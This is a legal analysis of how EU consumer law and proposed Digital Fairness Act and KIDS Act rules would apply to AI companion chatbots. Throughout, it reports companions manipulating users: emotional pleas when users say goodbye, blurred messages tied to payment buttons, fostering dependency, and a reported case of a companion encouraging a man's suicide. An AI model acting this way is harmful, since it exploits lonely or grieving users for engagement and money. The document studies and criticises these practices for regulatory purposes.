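Probably only the UCPD would cover Ana's subscription. The directive requires a likely effect on her decision to pay, but it does not require serious harm. It also applies equally to a sentence generated by a model and a sad message that a designer wrote for the cancellation screen years ago. The AI Act applies only if the manipulation comes from an AI system. This difference matters because much of the anthropomorphism in the Dublin review was in the interface.

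The AI Act may also cover harm that the UCPD does not. The clinic recounts press reports from 2023 about a 30-year-old Belgian man who died by suicide after an AI companion encouraged him to sacrifice himself to save the world from climate change. Death is plainly significant harm, and Article 5 of the AI Act covers decisions of every kind. The UCPD protects economic interests, so at most it could reach the tactics that kept him using the app. An authority applying the AI Act would still have to establish that the system used a purposefully manipulative technique or exploited a vulnerability listed in Article 5.

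The AI Act therefore covers some of the most serious cases and leaves to the UCPD most of the everyday ones, in which someone pays for another month or fails to cancel because a character sounded hurt.

### Why the directive is hard to use

The Commission considers EU consumer law "largely underused" online, partly because national courts and the Court of Justice have decided few cases about digital practices. Companion chatbots raise further difficulties.

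Goutbeek points out that the harm arises in private conversations and affects users unevenly. An inspector who visits a website sees the same misleading price as everyone else, but a chatbot's reply may appear only once, on one person's phone. Most of the farewells in the audit by De Freitas and his colleagues contained no manipulation, so an inspector who said goodbye once could easily see nothing wrong. A company could also argue that a reply captured in an isolated screenshot was an accident. An authority would have to repeat the test many times, as the researchers did, and would still learn little about what the app writes to someone who has used it for eight months.

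The influence also builds slowly. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulation can work over time and escape rules aimed at individual decisions. Article 9 lets a court consider the persistence of a practice, so Ana's lawyer could present eight months of messages. But the lawyer must connect them to a particular decision, and many small nudges may have deepened her attachment without any one of them causing her to buy anything.

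BEUC notes that the blacklist in Annex I doesn't address the use of emotional language to steer consumers towards a decision. The practice therefore needs a case-by-case assessment, which is slow and makes the outcome hard to predict. The AI Act's prohibitions have the same weakness.

The burden of proof is another problem. BEUC accepts that a screenshot can prove an obviously unfair design, and a needy plea with a payment button under it is a good example. But a screenshot can't show whether the plea appeared at that moment because Ana had mentioned her father, or whether the company had tested which pleas sell the most subscriptions. Ana doesn't have that information, but the company does. Article 12 of the directive lets courts require a trader to substantiate its factual claims, which BEUC considers too narrow because it doesn't cover other unfair practices. A court could probably make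 the company prove that a blurred message really existed, but "Please don't leave me alone tonight" is hardly a factual claim that the company could be required to substantiate.

This obstacle is smaller for undue influence than BEUC's general complaint suggests, because authorities can stop a practice without proving intention or loss. The missing evidence matters most for Article 9(c), which depends on what the company knew about Ana.

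Enforcement is also split between countries. National authorities can cooperate on cross-border cases, but BEUC lists several obstacles, including lengthy procedures, limited resources and expertise, and difficulty in acting against companies outside the EU. All five companies in the Dublin review are outside the EU. A consumer who pays €15 a month for a subscription has little reason to sue alone. Consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people at once, but the court may have to apply the law of each consumer's home country. In 2022 a German court that had to apply Italian law in a collective case first commissioned a comprehensive study of it. Supervision under the AI Act is also split, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes it as "highly fragmented and decentralized".

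### The Replika fine

Italy has penalised a companion chatbot company, but under data protection law. The country's data protection authority, Garante privacy, announced a €5 million fine on Luka Inc., the US company that runs Replika, in a press release titled *AI*. The decision, dated 10 April 2025, includes an order to comply. The European Data Protection Board's notice, also titled *AI*, lists the articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) behind the decision, which concern the lawfulness of processing, transparency, the company's responsibility and data protection by design.

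According to the clinic's summary, Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to verify users' ages. The Garante also opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model. A court challenge to the fine was pending when the release was published.

An authority can establish failings like these largely from a company's documents and its sign-up process. It doesn't need to read intimate conversations, show that a user felt pressured or work out what an average consumer would have done. This makes data protection law easier to use against a companion app, but the law does little about the conduct in Ana's case. Luka could write a proper privacy policy, find a valid legal basis and check every user's age, and still let Replika send adults messages pleading with them to stay.

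## What would the proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act change?

Two European Commission proposals from autumn 2026 deal with such messages more directly. The KIDS Act, published on 17 September, would regulate AI companions that minors can use. The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), published on 11 November, would replace the UCPD and add rules on digital practices to protect adults as well as minors. Neither is law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change both.

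The DFA would be a regulation, which binds companies directly instead of through national laws. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the proposal carries over the substance of the directive, including the general clause, the rules on aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. Undue influence would therefore stay prohibited, and Ana's lawyer would still have to meet the same test. Courts would presumably still follow the judgments in Orange Polska and Compass Banca. Two reworded provisions and a new chapter on digital fairness would help Ana.

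### Free conversation and personal circumstances

Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe this as one of several places where the draft turns existing interpretations of the directive into binding text. Ana's decision to spend 20 free minutes with Leo after his plea would then count as transactional, even if the app never asks her for money. The farewell experiments would also become more useful as evidence, because they measured how long people stayed rather than what they paid. The other requirements of undue influence would still apply.

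The test for vulnerable consumers would also change. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 5(3) of the directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity, while the proposed version lists disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The added words come from Article 9(c), which makes exploiting a misfortune a factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive.

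Bereavement would fit this list much better than it fits the present one. The move could also make Ana's case easier to prove. Article 9(c) requires her lawyer to prove that the company knew about her father. If the vulnerability test keeps its foreseeability standard, her lawyer could rely on that test instead and show only that the company could foresee how grieving users as a group would react to a plea.

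Sibony and colleagues welcome the change for recognising that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), is much less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she puts her criticism under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". In her view, vulnerability online depends on the situation, and exhaustion, emotional distress or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

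Both readings are defensible because the new text covers more than the directive's list but is more demanding than the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive. This is a serious weakness when the text is applied to companion apps, because a company could argue that legislators who required a *grave* circumstance meant to leave out ordinary loneliness.

### Is a pleading farewell a manipulative interface?

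Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover adults, and its wording requires neither power nor pressure. Article 10 would make it easier to challenge the promise of "one more thing" and Leo's blurred message, which is hard to call undue influence after Compass Banca.

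The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the DSA rule applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers, while Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. The wider scope matters for companion chatbots because an app in which one person talks privately to one character is hardly an online platform in the DSA's sense.

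It is less certain that a language model's sentence is part of an "interface". Most people would use the word for screens, menus and buttons, and a company could argue that Leo's plea is content displayed in the interface, like a film on a streaming site. But the DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. People also use a companion app through the conversation, where they type their goodbye and receive the offer to upgrade. The word "operating" seems wide enough to cover a company that runs a model which regularly answers goodbyes with pleas.

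If the courts follow the DSA's definition, Leo's plea is probably covered, at least when a payment button follows it. The argument for coverage is weaker for a single odd reply that the company neither wrote nor had reason to expect. A sad message on a cancellation screen raises no such doubt, because the company designed the screen. Parliament and the Council could settle the matter by adding a sentence stating that generated replies are covered.

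Article 10(2) would add a blacklist of deceptive designs in a new Part III of Annex I. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the draft that leaked shortly before publication, lists ten practices. Most concern shopping, such as ticking boxes for the customer in advance or stressing scarcity at checkout, but four could affect companion apps:

- making it much harder to cancel a service than to sign up
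- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made
- faking a notification that someone has contacted the user

An app that makes one plea for the user to stay would probably fall outside the entry on repeated requests, but an app that makes another after a second goodbye might be covered. A cancellation screen whose only way out is a button labelled "Abandon Leo" comes close to presenting refusal as the wrong choice. It is unclear whether the entry on fake notifications covers a phone alert reading "Leo sent you a message", because the message exists but no person wrote it.

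None of the ten entries, as Eastmoney describes them, specifically names emotional pleas. The Commission could add them later, because Article 10(3) would let it extend the new part of the blacklist by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require the legislature to amend the law. Sibony and colleagues support this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including practices that also occur offline. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute about the limits of this power is likely, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. A complete ban on a common design could be seen as an essential element.

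### An off switch for simulated relationships

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". According to Eastmoney's account of the leaked draft, the rule would cover AI systems that simulate an interpersonal relationship to encourage people to keep interacting, and users would have the right to switch this off. *Digital Fairness Act: EU moves to outlaw dark patterns and subscription traps* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the duty extends to features whose designers could reasonably have foreseen compulsive use, even if they did not intend it.

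For adults, then, Article 17 provides an off switch. When a user turns off autoplay on a video site, the videos remain, but it is much less clear what should remain on a companion app. If the "feature" is the whole simulated relationship, switching it off would turn Leo into an ordinary chatbot, which few of his users would want. If the feature is only the part of the relationship that serves to prolong conversations, Ana could keep Leo's warmth and switch off his pleas, jealousy and late-night notifications. The second reading fits the draft's reported focus on continued interaction, and it would give users an option they might use.

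Even so, the people who most need the switch seem least likely to use it. Ana would have to notice that a setting controlled Leo's pleas, find it, and decide that she no longer wanted him to miss her. The company would have a strong incentive to make turning the pleas off feel unkind. Article 29 should help with this last problem, because it would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. That would probably cover an app in which Leo begs Ana not to touch the setting.

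The Commission considered a stronger rule before making its proposal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in early 2025 the options included disabling addictive features by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission examined doing so for everyone in its impact assessment and rejected it, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in to such features. Consultation respondents are not a representative sample, and the 58% figure excludes those who opposed any action, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

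Her better argument is a comparison with cookie banners. Companies made consent to tracking difficult to navigate, and the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law. Confusing menus of off switches could have the same effect. EDRi had asked for more before the proposal came out. Its February position paper, *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026), called for fairness "by design and by default".

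An off-by-default setting would work differently for companions than for autoplay. If the narrow reading is right, a chatbot with pleas disabled would still be a companion, and users who enjoy a clingy character could turn them on. The concern about ruining the consumer experience is much weaker for pleas than for personalised recommendations. The Commission could have required pleas to be off by default without requiring the same for addictive features across the internet.

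Domínguez de Olazábal also asks how Article 17 relates to the bans on manipulation and unfair practices, since a company might defend a manipulative feature by pointing to its off switch. The proposal's structure doesn't give companies that defence. Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new chapter automatically unfair, but it doesn't follow that complying with one article makes a practice fair. It would still be useful for the text to say this explicitly, because the courts may otherwise take years to confirm it.

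### Coins, prices and intimate advertising

Several less prominent rules would affect how companion apps earn money. Article 14, which the Commission wrote mainly for games, would also apply to in-app currencies in companion apps. It would require traders to show the real-money value of items priced in a virtual currency that people pay for. If a product is aimed at minors, or the trader knows that minors use it, the currency would be off by default for minors until a parent approves it. Stanciuc adds that free trials could no longer become paid plans unless the customer actively accepts, and that people could cancel online in a few clicks.

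The rules on advertising would do less for someone like Ana. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health. An app could not use what a customer has confided about her depression to target her with advertisements. Information about her loneliness or her father's death may be just as useful to an advertiser, but it is not obviously sensitive data in this sense. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the impact assessment's preferred option.

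Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It could stop a company from charging its most attached users more, if they count as vulnerable. But neither article would oblige traders to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. A company could therefore often say that it didn't know, though this would be less convincing if its product stores what users tell it.

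### Stricter rules for minors

The KIDS Act would require more than an off switch. Roeingh (2026) analysed it in October, a month before the DFA proposal, in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. The rule covers the relationship as it develops, so it suits harm that builds up over months of individually harmless messages. An authority would not have to link the harm to a purchase.

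Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot could not, by default, reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. According to the preamble, persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Providers would also have to assess risks before releasing a product and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. Social networks, video-sharing platforms and games could not activate an embedded companion automatically or display it prominently to minors.

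Roeingh mainly objects that nobody knows where attachment becomes dependency. A child may confide in a companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. "Simulating a relationship" is just as hard to define, because a chatbot that is always empathetic and agreeable can feel like a friend without calling itself one. This behaviour can come from how companies train the underlying models, and Article 14 doesn't expressly address training.

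These difficulties make it hard for a provider to know whether its product is legal, but they are smaller for farewells. Roeingh's examples of where the grey area begins include a bot that acts upset when the child leaves and one that presents itself as irreplaceable. A company can test for both behaviours and remove them without first deciding how much comfort is too much.

Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that kept no record of them may miss a warning the next day. The safety exception is meant to deal with this, but to know which memories are necessary for safety, a provider may have to store and analyse conversations that the rule otherwise bars it from using.

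| Proposed rule | Form it takes for companion apps | Does it protect adults? |
|---|---|---|
| DFA, Article 10: manipulative interfaces and new blacklist | Ban | Yes |
| DFA, Article 17: addictive features | Off switch | Yes |
| DFA, Article 14: virtual currencies | Duty to show real prices; off by default for minors | Only the price display |
| KIDS Act, Article 14(1)(a): relationships likely to create dependency | Ban | No |
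| KIDS Act, Article 14(1)(b): memory between conversations | Off by default, with a safety exception | No |

Adults could benefit indirectly from the KIDS Act if a company designed one version of its chatbot for both minors and adults. A company that reliably kept minors out would have no reason to build that version. If Ana's app kept minors out, Leo could keep remembering her father and telling her that he can't live without her, subject only to the general rules and whatever she had switched off.

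### Who would enforce the new rules

The switch to a regulation is partly meant to let the Commission handle some cases itself, since it can only enforce rules that apply directly. Article 30(4) of the DFA would let it investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, these are practices that harm or are likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together representing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A popular app sold through app stores could meet that threshold if the new rules keep it.

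The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The difference is large for companies that earn most of their money outside those countries. If a US company had a turnover of €100 million, of which €20 million came from the countries concerned, the Commission could fine it up to €6 million, while the maximum fine under national law could be as low as €800,000.

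A central enforcer would help with slow cooperation and companies outside the EU, but the most revealing messages would still appear in private conversations. Authorities could check compliance with some of the new duties without reading those conversations. For example, an inspector can open an app's settings to see whether it has an off switch, and under Article 5(4)(c) a missing switch would be unfair even without proof that it affected anyone. Authorities may therefore start with missing switches and hidden prices and address chatbots' pleas later.

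The impact assessment estimates the benefits of the whole package at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of people's time, and Eastmoney reports ongoing costs to businesses of €678 million a year. Neither figure is specific to companion apps, but counting lost time is relevant to them because time is often the first thing their users lose.

### The dispute over addictive design

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the KIDS Act and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties. Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, calls the category "made-up". ITIF (2026) argues in a statement published the day after the DFA proposal that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical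 evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. Grady suggests that books and television might be addictive by the same definition.

"Excessive" needs a benchmark, and a regulator has no good way to decide how many hours with a companion are too many. But the test in consumer law is whether a practice distorts decisions, which doesn't require a medical diagnosis. Companion apps also offer a benchmark that books lack, because a user who types that she is going to bed has set her own limit. An authority can check whether the app respected that limit without deciding whether she is addicted.

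*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, reports that before the proposal, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. The commentary says this argument has some "surface appeal". For companion chatbots, the argument is partly right, because the UCPD can cover a plea with a payment button under it but is harder to apply to curiosity hooks and free conversation. In February 2026, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), called for a balance between consumer protection, competitiveness and a single digital market.

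In May 2026 Albert, Sax and Helberger proposed a more thorough reform in DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026). They would redefine professional diligence so that exploiting digital asymmetry would in itself breach it. Ana could then have based a claim on the company's power over her, without having to identify pressure in any particular message. The Commission instead chose to carry over the substance of the general clause and add specific rules, which give companies clearer instructions but leave gaps.

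BEUC supports the proposal, which its director general, Agustín Reyna, called a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control over their time and money (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Kitson also quotes Laura Ballarín Cereza, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, who said the proposal would "fill the gaps" in a body of law meant to act as a safety net.

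She was not speaking for Parliament. Neither Parliament nor the Council had a position on the text by 12 November. Parliament has called for legislation against addictive design since December 2023, and in February 2026 the Council recognised a need to close regulatory gaps, so both have endorsed the aim, but the form of the law is more controversial. Eastmoney reports that in mid-October the German government objected to a new law that cuts across several fields, preferred amending the existing directives, and considered the case for a regulation insufficiently proven. If the DFA is adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. Until then, Ana's case falls under the directive.
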